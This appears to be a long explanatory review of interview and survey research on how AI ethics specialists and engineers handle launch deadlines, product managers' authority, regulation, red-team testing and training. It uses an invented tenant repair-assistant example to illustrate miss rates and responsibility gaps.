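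Specialists adapt their recommendations to launch schedules. Four described negotiating which fixes a launch needed and spreading the others over later releases. One engineer found that most teams left responsible AI to the very end, and so concentrated on fixes that were still possible then and spent less time recommending new data. That is sensible, but for the repair assistant it would mean adjusting the urgency threshold while the model stayed bad at understanding non-native speakers. Rushed fixes can also cause new problems. One company introduced a list of blocked terms across all its systems before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke some of the other systems.

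Involving ethics specialists earlier would help. Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when teams consulted them at the idea stage, because their suggestions could still shape the product. But specialists can't always arrange this themselves. One manager who tried to track upcoming launches told Ahlawat and colleagues that teams sometimes kept the dates secret.

### Why product managers make the final call

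The product manager usually controls the budget, the engineers' time and the schedule. An ethics specialist controls none of these, so she can give advice but can seldom require changes. An applied scientist who joined a high-priority launch to reduce its harms learned that there were three months left and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The company had clear AI ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

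Some specialists think product teams should settle ethical trade-offs. Nine of the 26 people in Ahlawat and colleagues' study saw their main job as giving those teams accurate information, and felt they lacked the background to settle the trade-offs themselves. One applied scientist was frustrated that teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought the decision belonged to product managers, because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Specialists may have talked themselves into this view because they lack the power to decide, but the argument is still a good one. A specialist whose only job is to prevent harm has little reason to consider what users lose when a useful product is delayed. The difficulty is that product managers who must launch this quarter have just as little reason to consider the harm.

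Product managers might describe these decisions differently. Ten of the 26 participants were product or project managers, but they worked on AI ethics and did not run the products in dispute. Participants often admitted that they knew little about how product teams made decisions. A manager who says there is no time may be dealing with a contract, or with another safety problem that seems more urgent.

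Ali and colleagues' limited evidence from the product side suggests that many product teams barely notice the ethics specialists. They wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. They also interviewed a director, whom they call Siva, who had never felt the need to consult his company's fairness team. He said that small teams couldn't audit every product, and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He also said that ethical issues rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his company for racial bias in its algorithms. Six replies and one interview are far too few to show what product managers generally think, and the managers Smith and colleagues later interviewed seem more engaged.

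### A compromise over a generative feature

The applied scientist with the three-month deadline also told Ahlawat and colleagues about a dispute over the release of a generative AI product. The ethics team had looked at how people might misuse it and wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused any limits on that function, which it saw as an exciting feature that would help sell the product. After some argument, the product team kept the function and accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

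Ahlawat and colleagues don't identify the product or the function, so an invented example may help. Suppose an image generator lets users upload photographs of real people. The ethics team wants to remove this function because someone could make a humiliating fake picture of a classmate. The product team expects people to buy the product mainly to put themselves and their friends into pictures, so it keeps the function but agrees to block gory images and filter more prompts about weapons.

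Whether this is a good compromise depends on what kind of misuse was most likely. If most of it would have involved gore or weapons, the ethics team got most of what it needed. If most of it would have involved real people, the team didn't get the restriction that mattered, and those it did get had little effect on the product team. The two sides could also have looked for a narrower limit, such as allowing only pictures of the account holder.

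In the real case, nobody outside the company can tell how good the compromise was. The account comes from one side and doesn't cover how people used the product afterwards. None of the four studies tracked how a decision affected users, because the researchers were asking employees about their work.

It is also hard to know how typical the case is. Seven participants described similar turf wars, but one applied scientist supplied much of the most striking detail, including the three-month deadline, the poor test access and this dispute. Ahlawat and colleagues planned to ask how often a specialist's input leads to a meaningful product change, but they report no figure. They recommend that companies track how often they approve product changes that cross a bias threshold, which would provide much better evidence.

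Some specialists don't want to hold a product back until they have dealt with every risk. Five participants said that nobody can foresee or fix every problem in a new technology, and some thought a company needs to see how people use it. One agreed with a decision to market a new technology as very experimental, because that leaves room for mistakes and makes it easier to release. Such a label helps users who can check what the product gives them, but not people who never see the label, such as the classmate in the fake picture. Two participants also said that companies had already known about some of the problems that dominated the news after a generative product came out. Releasing a product to learn from real use is much harder to justify when the company already knows what will go wrong.

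### Three arguments that move product teams

Specialists usually can't order a change, so they have to persuade the product team to make it. Ahlawat and colleagues found three arguments that work, based on regulation, product quality and crises.

Regulation was the strongest influence. Half of the participants described taking guidance from legal and policy staff or setting priorities by regulatory risk. A law makes a vague danger concrete, because the company knows who will object and roughly what it could lose. One participant said that a single lawyer could override any amount of disagreement from executives by saying a regulation required something. Some companies had whole teams documenting models or making advert delivery fairer because of legislation.

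But three participants were frustrated that much of their teams' effort had moved to compliance, which left less for work that no law requires, such as explaining AI decisions to users or giving them more control. Ali and colleagues' interviewees also wanted regulation, partly so that someone would settle questions such as how large a gap in accuracy between groups is acceptable. Some worried that uniform rules could make things worse, for example by forcing every platform to collect demographic data. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same interviews, argues that regulation could also protect the specialists.

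When specialists can't cite a law, they often talk about product quality. One specialist whom Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and told them she was there to help them make a better product. Some specialists use this argument as a tactic, but eight of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants sincerely equated ethical AI with a product that works well and consistently for each user. Their view is reasonable, since few businesses want to buy a chatbot that invents facts or insults people.

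The quality argument is weak when a problem affects few users. In the repair case, making the assistant as accurate for non-native speakers as for native speakers would lower the overall miss rate by only 1.6 percentage points, and the team already meets its target. An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team doubted that such a small part of the platform would affect its main goals. Pleasing users can also conflict with the good of society. The same engineer described executives who wanted to cut political content of all kinds to make the platform more entertaining, until an integrity team argued that some of it had social value.

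In a crisis, specialists briefly get the power they normally lack. During elections, public unrest, or a scandal that threatens the company's reputation, product teams accept changes they would usually resist. Some of this work lasts. For example, one engineer's method for telling apart types of sensitive content in high-risk periods grew into a broader project. But harm that stays out of sight, like the misfiled repair calls, creates no crisis, and when a crisis does start, people have often already been hurt.

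Companies almost never act on a concern that fits none of these arguments. One manager said that if a fairness fix addresses no near-term legal risk and clearly hurts the product's results, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Ahlawat and colleagues call this minimum viable ethics, after the minimum viable product. It can still prevent serious harm, because laws cover some of the worst cases and a more reliable product is often safer. But it is much narrower than the principles many companies publish, which makes it a form of decoupling.

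### Red teams for generative AI

Companies now commonly have red teams test generative AI before release. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who do or study this work in China. Five were university researchers, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience. Because the country, job and legal system are different, the interviews can't show how American companies have changed since 2023, but participants raised several of the same complaints.

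Testing still came late. Eleven participants said it started after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release. By then, a serious finding threatens the launch. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted to a red teamer that it would save trouble to let the defending blue team win. In another case, testers broke into the system behind an AI weather service, paused its sensors and fabricated disaster reports. Leaders first thought the reports could help with publicity, but later angrily ordered the testers to stop. The attack had exposed a flaw in the system's basic design that the defenders could not fix.

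Red teams also tended to be small and junior. One government project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. Few participants drew on research about users, and when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, their answers were vague.

China already regulates generative AI, so these interviews also give some indication of what happens once specialists get the law that many of the Americans wanted. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and internet-monitoring firms. Such lists partly reflect what the Chinese government wants to suppress, so they are a poor guide to how a fairness law would work elsewhere. An engineer at an online shopping company described an attitude that is probably more relevant to other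 countries. She said the company would aim to be "the second least" compliant on AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out and the safest company would give its customers a worse experience.

Some people aimed to do more than the minimum. At a company developing an AI system for psychological therapy, staff offered to meet test users who showed signs of distress and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. The engineer who described this called it a duty, because those users were helping the company test its product.

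## Interviews with engineers, data scientists and designers

Most people who build AI products have no ethics duties in their job descriptions, but they choose recordings, set thresholds and lay out screens, often months before an ethics specialist sees the product. Researchers interview them about what problems they notice and whether they feel responsible for those problems. They also ask about ethical agency, the power to act on an ethical judgement at work, which people can lack even when their judgement is good.

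Interviewees' answers have changed since 2019. Early interviewees often thought that ethics had little to do with their daily work, while recent ones tend to recognise the problems but say that their employers keep them from acting. It is less clear whether employers are the main obstacle.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia for *Attributions of Ethical Responsibility by Artificial Intelligence Practitioners* (2020). The practitioners accepted some ethical responsibility but attributed much of it to others. They saw themselves as working between powerful organisations, which set the terms for what gets built, and users, who decide what to do with it. Attributing responsibility to others may partly be moral disengagement, but it can also accurately describe who has authority.

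Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*. One, who led development at a small healthcare company, said that medical regulation was so strict and clear that staff thought about ethics even less. Leaving decisions to the law can be sensible, because a regulator with years of experience with patient data will probably write better rules than a programmer could in an afternoon. But rules only cover problems that somebody foresaw. Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that regulation makes developers more aware of ethical issues, which doesn't quite fit this interviewee's account. Perhaps a rule makes people do one particular check and also gives them a reason to stop looking for other problems.

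Between February and October 2022, a researcher interviewed 40 AI developers in several countries for about 45 minutes each. One developer pointed out that no regulation specified which misinformation online platforms should remove, so technologists had to work it out themselves and consumers had to deal with whatever got through.

Passing a decision to someone else only makes sense if they know there is a decision to make. An engineer on the landlords' repair assistant could truthfully say that landlords choose how to use the product and that a lawyer approved the recordings. But the landlords don't know that the assistant misses 18% of urgent calls from non-native speakers, and the lawyer only answered a question about consent. Leaving the choice to the landlords would be much more reasonable if the engineer told them about the missed calls and offered them a more sensitive setting, though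 the tenants would still have no say.

### Looking after one part

AI products usually combine parts from different teams and companies, so a developer can easily feel responsible for only one part. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. The engineers often thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were for somebody earlier or later in the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which discusses their interviews, warns that developers who think this way may ignore harm that arises outside the part they control.

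Suppose one engineer maintains the part of the repair assistant that turns speech into text, and another maintains the part that reads the text and decides whether the call is urgent. The transcript is usable for 98% of urgent calls from native speakers and 84.5% of those from non-native speakers. Given a usable transcript, the second part recognises 97% of urgent calls, whoever is calling. It marks every garbled transcript as routine. The share of urgent calls that reach the crew is then:

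native speakers: 98% × 97% ≈ 95%

non-native speakers: 84.5% × 97% ≈ 82%

The engineer who handles urgency can truthfully say that her part treats both groups of callers alike. Her colleague can say that his part only transcribes speech, and that a garbled word harms nobody until other software acts on it. If the software can detect garbled transcripts, the urgency engineer could remove much of the danger by sending those calls to a person. But she has no reason to consider this unless someone tests the whole assistant on different callers.

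Some developers say that technology itself is neutral. Several of the 40 developers interviewed in 2022 raised this idea without being asked. One said that an algorithm only optimises for something, so fairness depends on the data and on how people use the system. Another denied that data could be biased at all. Developers found this position harder to maintain when they talked about their own work. One data scientist described measuring safety and fairness separately and deciding how much of each to accept, which is not a neutral choice.

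The neutrality argument has some merit, since the developer of a general speech tool can't foresee every product that will use it. But she can measure which accents the tool handles badly and document the results. This is a much smaller duty than preventing every possible harm, and it would give people who build on the tool a reason to test for the problem.

### Ethics as too abstract for the task

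In 2019, some developers didn't see ethics as relevant to their work. Vakkuri and colleagues' six interviewees came from companies ranging from fewer than 25 employees to more than 100,000. All six agreed that taking ethics into account was useful for their organisation, but said their development practices didn't do so. One chief technology officer avoided the word "ethics" because everybody understands it differently and may conclude that it is irrelevant to their job. A healthcare developer thought that AI, except perhaps at companies like Google, wasn't advanced enough to need much ethical thought.

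Their answers changed when the questions were concrete. The researchers mostly avoided the word "ethics" and asked, for example, whether anyone could trace a decision in the software to the person who had made it. People at all five companies cared whether developers could understand how the system worked, but only three of the companies had clearly acted on it. So the unfamiliar word was only part of the problem. Six people are far too few to represent an industry, and the interviews took place more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

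The developers interviewed in 2022 knew more about the subject. Thirty-two of the 40 could describe at least one ethical debate in their field in some detail, most often about biased data, and three knew of none. They more often objected that the principles lacked a definition. Ten said nobody could code principles such as fairness into an algorithm, seven said it was possible, and 17 said some principles were easier to build in than others but all needed a concrete definition.

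On the repair line, fairness could mean that the assistant misses the same share of urgent calls from each group, or that it wakes the crew unnecessarily at the same rate for each group. Making the miss rates more equal can make the false alarm rates less equal. An engineer who asks which one the company wants is raising a real technical difficulty, not avoiding ethics. If nobody answers, she will probably go back to the overall miss rate, because that already has a target.

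### Learning without guidance

Developers often have to settle ethical questions by themselves. In 2022, 27 of the 37 developers who answered said that at some point in the previous five years they hadn't known the ethical thing to do with a dataset or model. One of the 40 developers in the study said that companies used to advise against collecting data on race unless a product needed it, but now wanted products to work equally well for people of every race. To check this, the developer would have had to infer users' race from other data, which also raises a privacy problem.

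That developer could ask policy experts inside the company, but only four of the 40 had access to experts of any kind. Fifteen had asked, or would ask, trusted colleagues, and 11 would go to their managers. Nine said they had nowhere to go. Only one would consult the people the system affects. Nobody mentioned a code of ethics, although organisations have published nearly 100 for AI. Twelve had received some ethics training at university, but for most of them it covered only compliance topics such as data security.

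Colleagues can help a developer assess a model because they know how it works, but they have the same deadline and may have the same blind spots. *Excuses, Excuses*, a philosophical paper on the professional identity of AI developers, draws on earlier interview research to argue that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role but lack a strong professional community that could examine their choices.

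Being able to ask for help is no use to a developer who doesn't recognise that a choice is ethical. The 2022 interviewees decided which data to keep, which model to use and what the system should optimise, and they commonly saw these decisions as technical. The repair assistant's single 8% target for all callers was one such choice. The team could have set it differently at almost no cost and without asking an executive.

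Medical AI researchers described similar informal learning two years later. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on two focus groups held in 2024 with 13 people from five US universities. One participant began to think seriously about ethics only after journal reviewers raised it. Another said they had received so little training that "sometimes I don't even know what the problems are". Participants also said everyone around them talked about accuracy and hardly anyone about ethics. They asked for clearer guidelines, checklists and bioethicists on their teams.

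More than half of the participants were graduate students or research assistants, and none worked for a company, so their needs may differ from those of a product team. They still faced some commercial pressure, and one complained that the focus often shifts to profit once big companies get involved.

### Raising a concern, dropping it or leaving

Developers who recognise a problem still have to get something done about it. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people who work in software and interviewed 21, across five continents. They let people name their own concerns, whereas earlier researchers had typically asked about a principle chosen in advance, such as fairness. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their whole industry should exist, and some people objected to surveillance or to military uses of their work. Not all of them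 built AI, but developers object in much the same ways whether or not they do.

Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. Widder and colleagues attribute this partly to employers' incentives and partly to personal precarity, meaning how much a person would suffer from losing the job. For example, an engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on her employer risks far more by refusing a task than a colleague with savings and citizenship. Two people with the same ethical view may therefore behave very differently. Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics programmes should help practitioners build power, including collective power, as well as identify problems.

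How easily a concern can be resolved also depends on what it is about. If a bug exposes private messages, the fix is obvious, and a manager can approve it without giving up the product. An engineer who objects to building a surveillance system at all cannot propose a similar fix, because any compromise would leave the company selling surveillance.

Designers sometimes try to change a company without confronting it. For *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work* (2021), Richmond Wong interviewed user experience professionals at large US technology companies. These professionals looked for ways to make social values visible to colleagues and build them into company processes, but they often relied on the industry's own reasoning. For example, a designer working on a company's repair phone line might present an option to speak to a person early in the call as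 a way to reduce abandoned calls. This could get the option approved, but the team might drop it if abandoned calls didn't fall.

Four of the 40 developers in the 2022 interviews knew what was right but could not do it. Three left their team or company as a result. They had found nowhere to get help and didn't consider whistleblowing an option. The fourth, who believed that companies blacklist people who break ranks, stayed because the team had handled other ethical issues well.

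A developer who resigns over an ethical objection no longer has to take part in the work, but the company loses the person who objected. Resigning puts pressure on the employer only if managers learn the reason and struggle to find a replacement. Some public resignations from frontier laboratories have drawn wide attention, but an engineer who quietly moves to another company probably changes little at the old one.

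Other answers in the same interviews were more encouraging. The researcher asked whether developers could pause a project, or take part of a live product out of use, to investigate a possible harm. Of the 37 who answered, 17 said they could, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they had no such authority. Seven interviewees cited cases where developers had stopped a project for ethical reasons. One said that people who did this almost always received praise.

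Not all of the interviewees wanted more power. Sixteen thought developers in their role should be able to pause a project, but 18 thought they should only be able to escalate the issue. Many thought junior developers should speak up and senior ones should act. They also recognised that withdrawing a live product can hurt people. For instance, switching off the repair line at midnight could leave tenants with nobody to ring about a gas leak.

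These answers should be read with some caution. Pausing a project for an afternoon is very different from delaying a launch by ten weeks, and someone who has never tried either may overestimate what a manager would allow. The interviewer and the developers had also agreed not to discuss particular projects or employers. This protected the developers' jobs, but it also means that nobody can compare what they said with what happened to a product.

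### Does more training help?

Deng and colleagues reviewed industry studies and found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI but often still lacked the training and organisational support to do the work well.

Vlasceanu and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, argue that support matters far more. They draw on interviews with AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. They use grounded theory, which builds an explanation from what interviewees say instead of starting with a hypothesis to test. They describe every participant as having ethical awareness without ethical agency. One engineer thought all the usual concerns were valid but said "none of them get raised".

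Vlasceanu and Collins identify several obstacles besides the pressure to work quickly. Engineers far from end users feel less responsible for what happens to them, and companies hand ethics over to tools and checkboxes. Commercial pressure wears down people's motivation over the years. Engineers also have to make ethical judgements without training. Even so, Vlasceanu and Collins conclude that more ethics training will not fix this, because the problem lies in how companies organise and reward the work.

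The University of Manchester's announcement of the findings, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), adds that many engineers described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce. Vlasceanu, who conducted the interviews, says there that raising concerns harms people professionally. The announcement does not give the number of interviewees. The researchers plan a larger survey to test the results.

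Interviewees have an obvious reason to say that their company wouldn't allow something, since that is more comfortable than admitting they didn't try. People who agree to an interview about AI ethics also probably care about it more than the colleagues who ignored the invitation. When engineers in very different workplaces all give the same explanation, they may face the same obstacle or just explain themselves in the same way.

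But some people in charge, who gain little by admitting the problem, agree with the engineers. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes a report by the consultancy EY in which 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. EY sells advice on governance, and many organisations that deploy AI don't build it, so the figure is weak evidence about AI developers in particular. Still, the finding makes it less likely that engineers are simply inventing the pressure.

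The remark that nobody raises concerns is ambiguous. Engineers lack power if managers reject the concerns they raise. They also lack power if they keep quiet because they have seen a colleague lose a promotion for speaking up, even though no manager has to refuse anything. But if they keep quiet because they assume somebody else will speak, or because the conversation would be awkward, managers might have agreed to the change. An interviewer who hears only that nobody spoke can't easily tell these cases apart. It would help to know how many concerns each engineer had raised, what happened to each one, and what happened to the engineer afterwards.

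Nearly half of those who answered in the 2022 interviews also said they could pause a project themselves, which makes it hard to believe that engineers generally lack power. Those interviews ended as technology layoffs were increasing, so engineers may have less power now. The two sets of interviews asked different people different questions. The safest reading is that ethical agency varies a good deal between jobs and companies, and that some engineers have very little.

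The Manchester conclusion about training goes further than its evidence. If a lack of training is one of the obstacles, providing it should do some good. The medical researchers asked for training because they couldn't always recognise the problems, and engineers who can discuss bias when an interviewer prompts them may still overlook it in their own data during routine work, such as choosing recordings, when nothing prompts them to think about ethics.

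It helps to treat a fix as the last of three steps. An engineer has to notice the problem, raise it, and get the company to act:

chance of a fix = chance of noticing × chance of raising × chance that the company acts

Suppose engineers notice half of the problems in their work and raise 40% of those, and the company fixes a quarter of the problems raised. The company then fixes 5% of all the problems. If training increases the share engineers notice to 80%, the company fixes 8%. If managers instead act on three quarters of the concerns they hear, it fixes 15%. With both changes, it fixes 24%.

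In this invented example, changing what managers do helps more than training, but training adds nine percentage points once managers listen, compared with three before. Vlasceanu and Collins would be right to dismiss training if engineers already noticed nearly every problem, but their interviews can't show that. Training could also backfire if engineers learned to see more problems, watched managers ignore them, and stopped raising any.

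The balance also changes during a project. When the engineers on the repair assistant chose recordings from two landlords with few immigrant tenants, they could probably have added a third landlord without asking anyone's permission, if they had known that it mattered. Three weeks before launch, everybody on the team could understand the problem and still be unable to get ten more weeks.

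## Surveys of practitioners

Interviews with a few dozen volunteers can show why an engineer kept quiet about a problem, but not how many engineers do the same. In surveys, researchers put the same questions to hundreds of people, so they can count the answers and compare them across jobs, countries and company sizes. The answers are less detailed, because someone who ticks "often" doesn't have to describe the last time it happened.

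*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Two thirds came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through AI forums and social media. The invitation didn't mention ethics, so it probably attracted fewer people who already cared about the subject. Nearly half of the participants were developers, software architects or data scientists, and 18% were managers. Participants reported how well they knew nine ethical principles and eight laws or governance initiatives, how often they considered ethics at work, and what they did to reduce risks.

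Among the 307 participants with experience of developing AI, privacy was the best-known principle, with 92% at least somewhat familiar with it, followed by transparency (89%) and accountability (88%). When asked how often they considered ethical principles in their work, 24% of these participants said always, 45% said often, and 12% said rarely or never.

This looks much better than the interviews suggest, but a team can consider a principle and then launch anyway. More specific questions produced lower figures. Of 34 requirements analysts, who specify what a system must do, 56% said they always or often included ethical principles in the requirements. About 52% of managers said their company regularly audited its AI systems for ethics. The lower figures are consistent with good intentions being more common than procedures, but they don't prove that anyone exaggerated, because different people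 answered each question.

Of the managers surveyed, 57% said their company built ethical principles into its products moderately or extremely effectively. They were less clear about who was responsible for doing this. Managers could choose more than one group, and 64% chose the development team, 64% upper management, 43% the ethics committee, and 43% the legal team. Sharing responsibility this widely could produce the problem of many hands, unless the company also makes one person accountable for each product.

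Of the 34 analysts, 20 said ethical requirements improved their projects and 10 said the requirements got in the way. This gives the Porter hypothesis a little support, but these are opinions, and nobody measured the projects' costs.

### Differences between jobs, regions and companies

In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, about 92% of managers considered ethical principles at least occasionally, compared with 85% of developers and 75% of requirements analysts. People's jobs accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how well they knew the principles, but about 16% of the variation in how often they considered them. Developers and managers may therefore know the principles about equally well but differ in how often they consider them, perhaps because ethical questions come up more often in a manager's work.

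People's jobs also affected how they looked for bias. Two thirds of the quality assurance staff tested results for vulnerable groups, but this was one of the least common methods among developers. If developers leave this check to testers, problems like the one the landlords' repair assistant had with non-native speakers will probably surface late, when fixing them threatens the launch.

European practitioners reported knowing every principle except privacy less well than practitioners elsewhere, although the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules. Perhaps people who have to comply with a detailed law become more aware of what they don't know. The gap may also be due to chance, because the researchers tested many differences at once, which makes false positives likely. After they corrected for this, only gender still had a statistically significant link with knowledge of the principles.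 Women reported knowing them better and applying them more often. Knowledge of specific laws and initiatives did differ significantly by region. Europeans were the most familiar with the EU's AI Act, and North Americans were the most familiar with the other initiatives.

Knowledge of laws and initiatives also varied with company size, and was lowest in companies with up to five employees and in those with more than 100. Very small companies may lack the time, while large ones may leave the subject to policy teams. But the top category includes both firms of 150 people and the technology giants, so the result is weak evidence about the companies that build the most widely used AI.

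Percentages for the smallest groups need particularly careful interpretation. For example, 89% of European requirements analysts, or eight out of nine, made privacy a top priority.

### Practitioners and the public

AI practitioners set ethical limits on behalf of people who may have different priorities. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared the priorities of 175 AI practitioners, 743 people chosen to match the US census, and 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online such as labelling data. Participants picked the five most important values from a list of 12, rated values in scenarios such as a clinic predicting disease, and chose between conflicting values.

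In the first task, where participants picked five values, 76% of the public picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often. But when participants rated each value separately, practitioners rated most of them, including fairness, lower than the public did. Whether practitioners appear to care more about fairness than the public therefore depends on the question. Picking five values shows which ones people prioritize, while separate ratings show how much people care about each value when they don't have to choose between them.

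When values conflicted, majorities in every group put privacy ahead of both performance and fairness. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned towards fairness. Participants as a whole preferred performance for the clinic and film recommendations, but fairness for bank loans and advertising.

*From Values to Frameworks* (2026) points out that these choices don't reveal people's reasons. Someone who puts performance first at a clinic may be thinking of patients whose disease the system would otherwise miss, which is also an ethical concern.

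Differences in who took part explain some of the gap between practitioners and the public. Jakesch and colleagues recruited 156 of the 175 practitioners through Twitter, and 52% of practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public. Politics explained about 27% of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness. The practitioner group also included fewer women and far fewer Black people, who tended to rate the values more highly, and these differences explained about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings. Hiring a more representative workforce might therefore narrow the gap, but most of it would remain.

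### Why surveys rank values differently

Other surveys give different rankings. Deng and colleagues compared four and found that fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in two of them, Jakesch and colleagues' survey and Khan, Akbar and colleagues' *AI Ethics* (2022). Both principles ranked below reliability, safety and accountability in the other two, Aastha Pant and colleagues' *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2024), which surveyed 100 practitioners, and Lauren Olson and colleagues' *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025).

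The surveys differed in their respondents and their questions. Khan and colleagues asked 99 people in 20 countries whether they agreed that each principle mattered, so respondents didn't have to choose between principles. Law practitioners were the largest group, at 29%, and they may especially value decisions that can be explained. The meaning of the terms also depends on the product. Developers of film recommendations and loan software could both rank fairness honestly while thinking of very different harms.

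Deng and colleagues say that privacy came first in all four surveys, but the original figures only partly support this. In Khan and colleagues' results, privacy came third, with 70% of respondents endorsing it, compared with 78% for transparency and 72% for accountability. The gap between privacy and transparency was eight people. In Jakesch and colleagues' survey, privacy came out ahead in direct comparisons, but the public chose safety most often.

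Privacy still ranks high almost everywhere, and the most likely reason is the law. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018, so many practitioners already have privacy duties at work. Among the requirements analysts Baldwin and colleagues surveyed, privacy ranked first in North America and Europe but third elsewhere. This fits the legal explanation, although the groups were tiny.

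Protecting privacy also involves familiar technical tasks, whereas somebody has to define fairness anew for each product. This may make privacy look better protected than it is. Of 12 security and privacy experts who told Baldwin and colleagues what their companies did about AI risks, 11 mentioned access controls, but only four mentioned technologies designed to protect privacy. Access controls keep intruders away from the data, but a company can have them and still collect data it shouldn't.

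### How 30% can become 84%

In this invented example, researchers invite 1,000 engineers to take a survey about fairness. Three hundred of them compared their product's errors across groups of users before their last launch, so the true rate is 30%.

Engineers who made the comparison are more interested in the subject, so 40% of them reply, while only 20% of the others do. The researchers get 120 replies from the first group and 140 from the second, so even if everyone answers honestly, 46% of respondents will say they made the comparison.

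Some people also want to look good. If a quarter of the 140 falsely say they compared the groups, another 35 people answer yes, and the figure rises to 60%.

Suppose the survey instead asks, "Do you consider fairness in your work?" Of the remaining 105 engineers, 63 can truthfully answer yes because they once discussed fairness in a meeting. The share answering yes is then 84%, although the products have not changed.

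Real surveys rarely show how large each of these effects is, but the wish to look good clearly affects some official statements about ethics. When Baldwin and colleagues asked AI researchers how they wrote the ethics statements in their papers, one replied, "Honestly I lie", explaining that they kept rewording the same two sentences about the work posing no risk. Anonymity seems to help, since no one would admit this in a signed paper, but it can't correct for respondents who sincerely overestimate what they do.

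### Have attitudes changed?

Surveys from different years could show whether practitioners now take ethics more seriously. An early one, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), surveyed 267 people on teams that built machine learning products to check how common the problems from its 35 interviews were. The researchers wrote to contacts at more than 40 companies, asked them to pass the survey on, and advertised it online. Recruiting for the interviews had been difficult, partly because many contacts feared that the press would learn which company they worked for.

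Marie Oldfield compared a newer survey with this one in *Technical Challenges and Perception* (2024). According to Deng and colleagues, a larger share of Oldfield's respondents considered fairness important in their modelling work, and Oldfield saw this as a general shift among practitioners. Vaast's repeat interviews also suggest a real shift, but its size is much less certain because Holstein and colleagues' survey spread from one contact to the next. A different set of contacts could have produced a different percentage in the same year.

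Jacques Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe for *Doing versus Saying* (2024). According to Deng and colleagues, most of the executives agreed that their companies had responsible AI policies, but companies struggled to apply the guidelines that large technology firms had published, largely because the guidelines weren't tied to particular stages of development. Executives have an obvious reason to say that a policy exists and much less reason to admit that it is hard to use, so the admission is more believable. It suggests that some decoupling of policy from practice is unintentional.

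### Deadlines and silence

Survey respondents tend to blame ethical problems on a lack of knowledge, whereas interviewees often blame deadlines and managers. In Khan and colleagues' survey, 82% agreed that a lack of ethical knowledge was an obstacle, 70% blamed missing legal frameworks, and 69% blamed a lack of bodies to monitor the industry. Deng and colleagues cite several other surveys in which a lack of knowledge or training was the main obstacle.

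These answers are some evidence against the view that training would do little because engineers already understand the problems. But Khan and colleagues took their list of obstacles from earlier research and asked people whether they agreed with each one. Someone can agree that the profession needs more knowledge and still think the launch date caused the last bad decision. People may also be more comfortable saying that people in general lack knowledge than that their own manager ignored a warning.

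Participants in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) described a lack of understanding, but also a shortage of time, extra costs and companies' reluctance to pay for ethical work. The researchers interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51. Only 6% of the survey respondents were employed as AI software developers, although more than a quarter worked on both AI and other software.

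Two thirds of respondents to the survey called collaboration between disciplines important or extremely critical for responsible AI. Yet about 30% never worked with experts from fields such as ethics or law on AI projects, and only about 4% always did. Some of those who never did may have wanted to but had no such expert at their company.

Most respondents also felt responsible for the ethical effects of their software and said that their own values matched their employer's. This is hard to reconcile with interviews in which engineers say they are powerless. Perhaps people and companies agree on values in general and disagree only when acting on a value would delay a product. Surveys can easily miss such disagreements. Jakesch and colleagues asked people to choose one value from each of five pairs, such as privacy and performance, but none of the pairs set a value against a launch date. The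 repair team's managers could choose fairness over performance on such a survey and still refuse the ten-week delay.

EY's finding about organisations that bypassed governance to deploy AI faster addresses this problem more directly, because it concerns past actions and is less affected by good intentions. But it doesn't show how often each organisation did so, and one that skipped a single form counts the same as one that routinely ignores its reviewers.

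A survey could count how often people raise the problems they notice and ask those who stayed silent to choose a reason. Questions about specific losses, like those James Bessen and colleagues asked AI startups, would also help.

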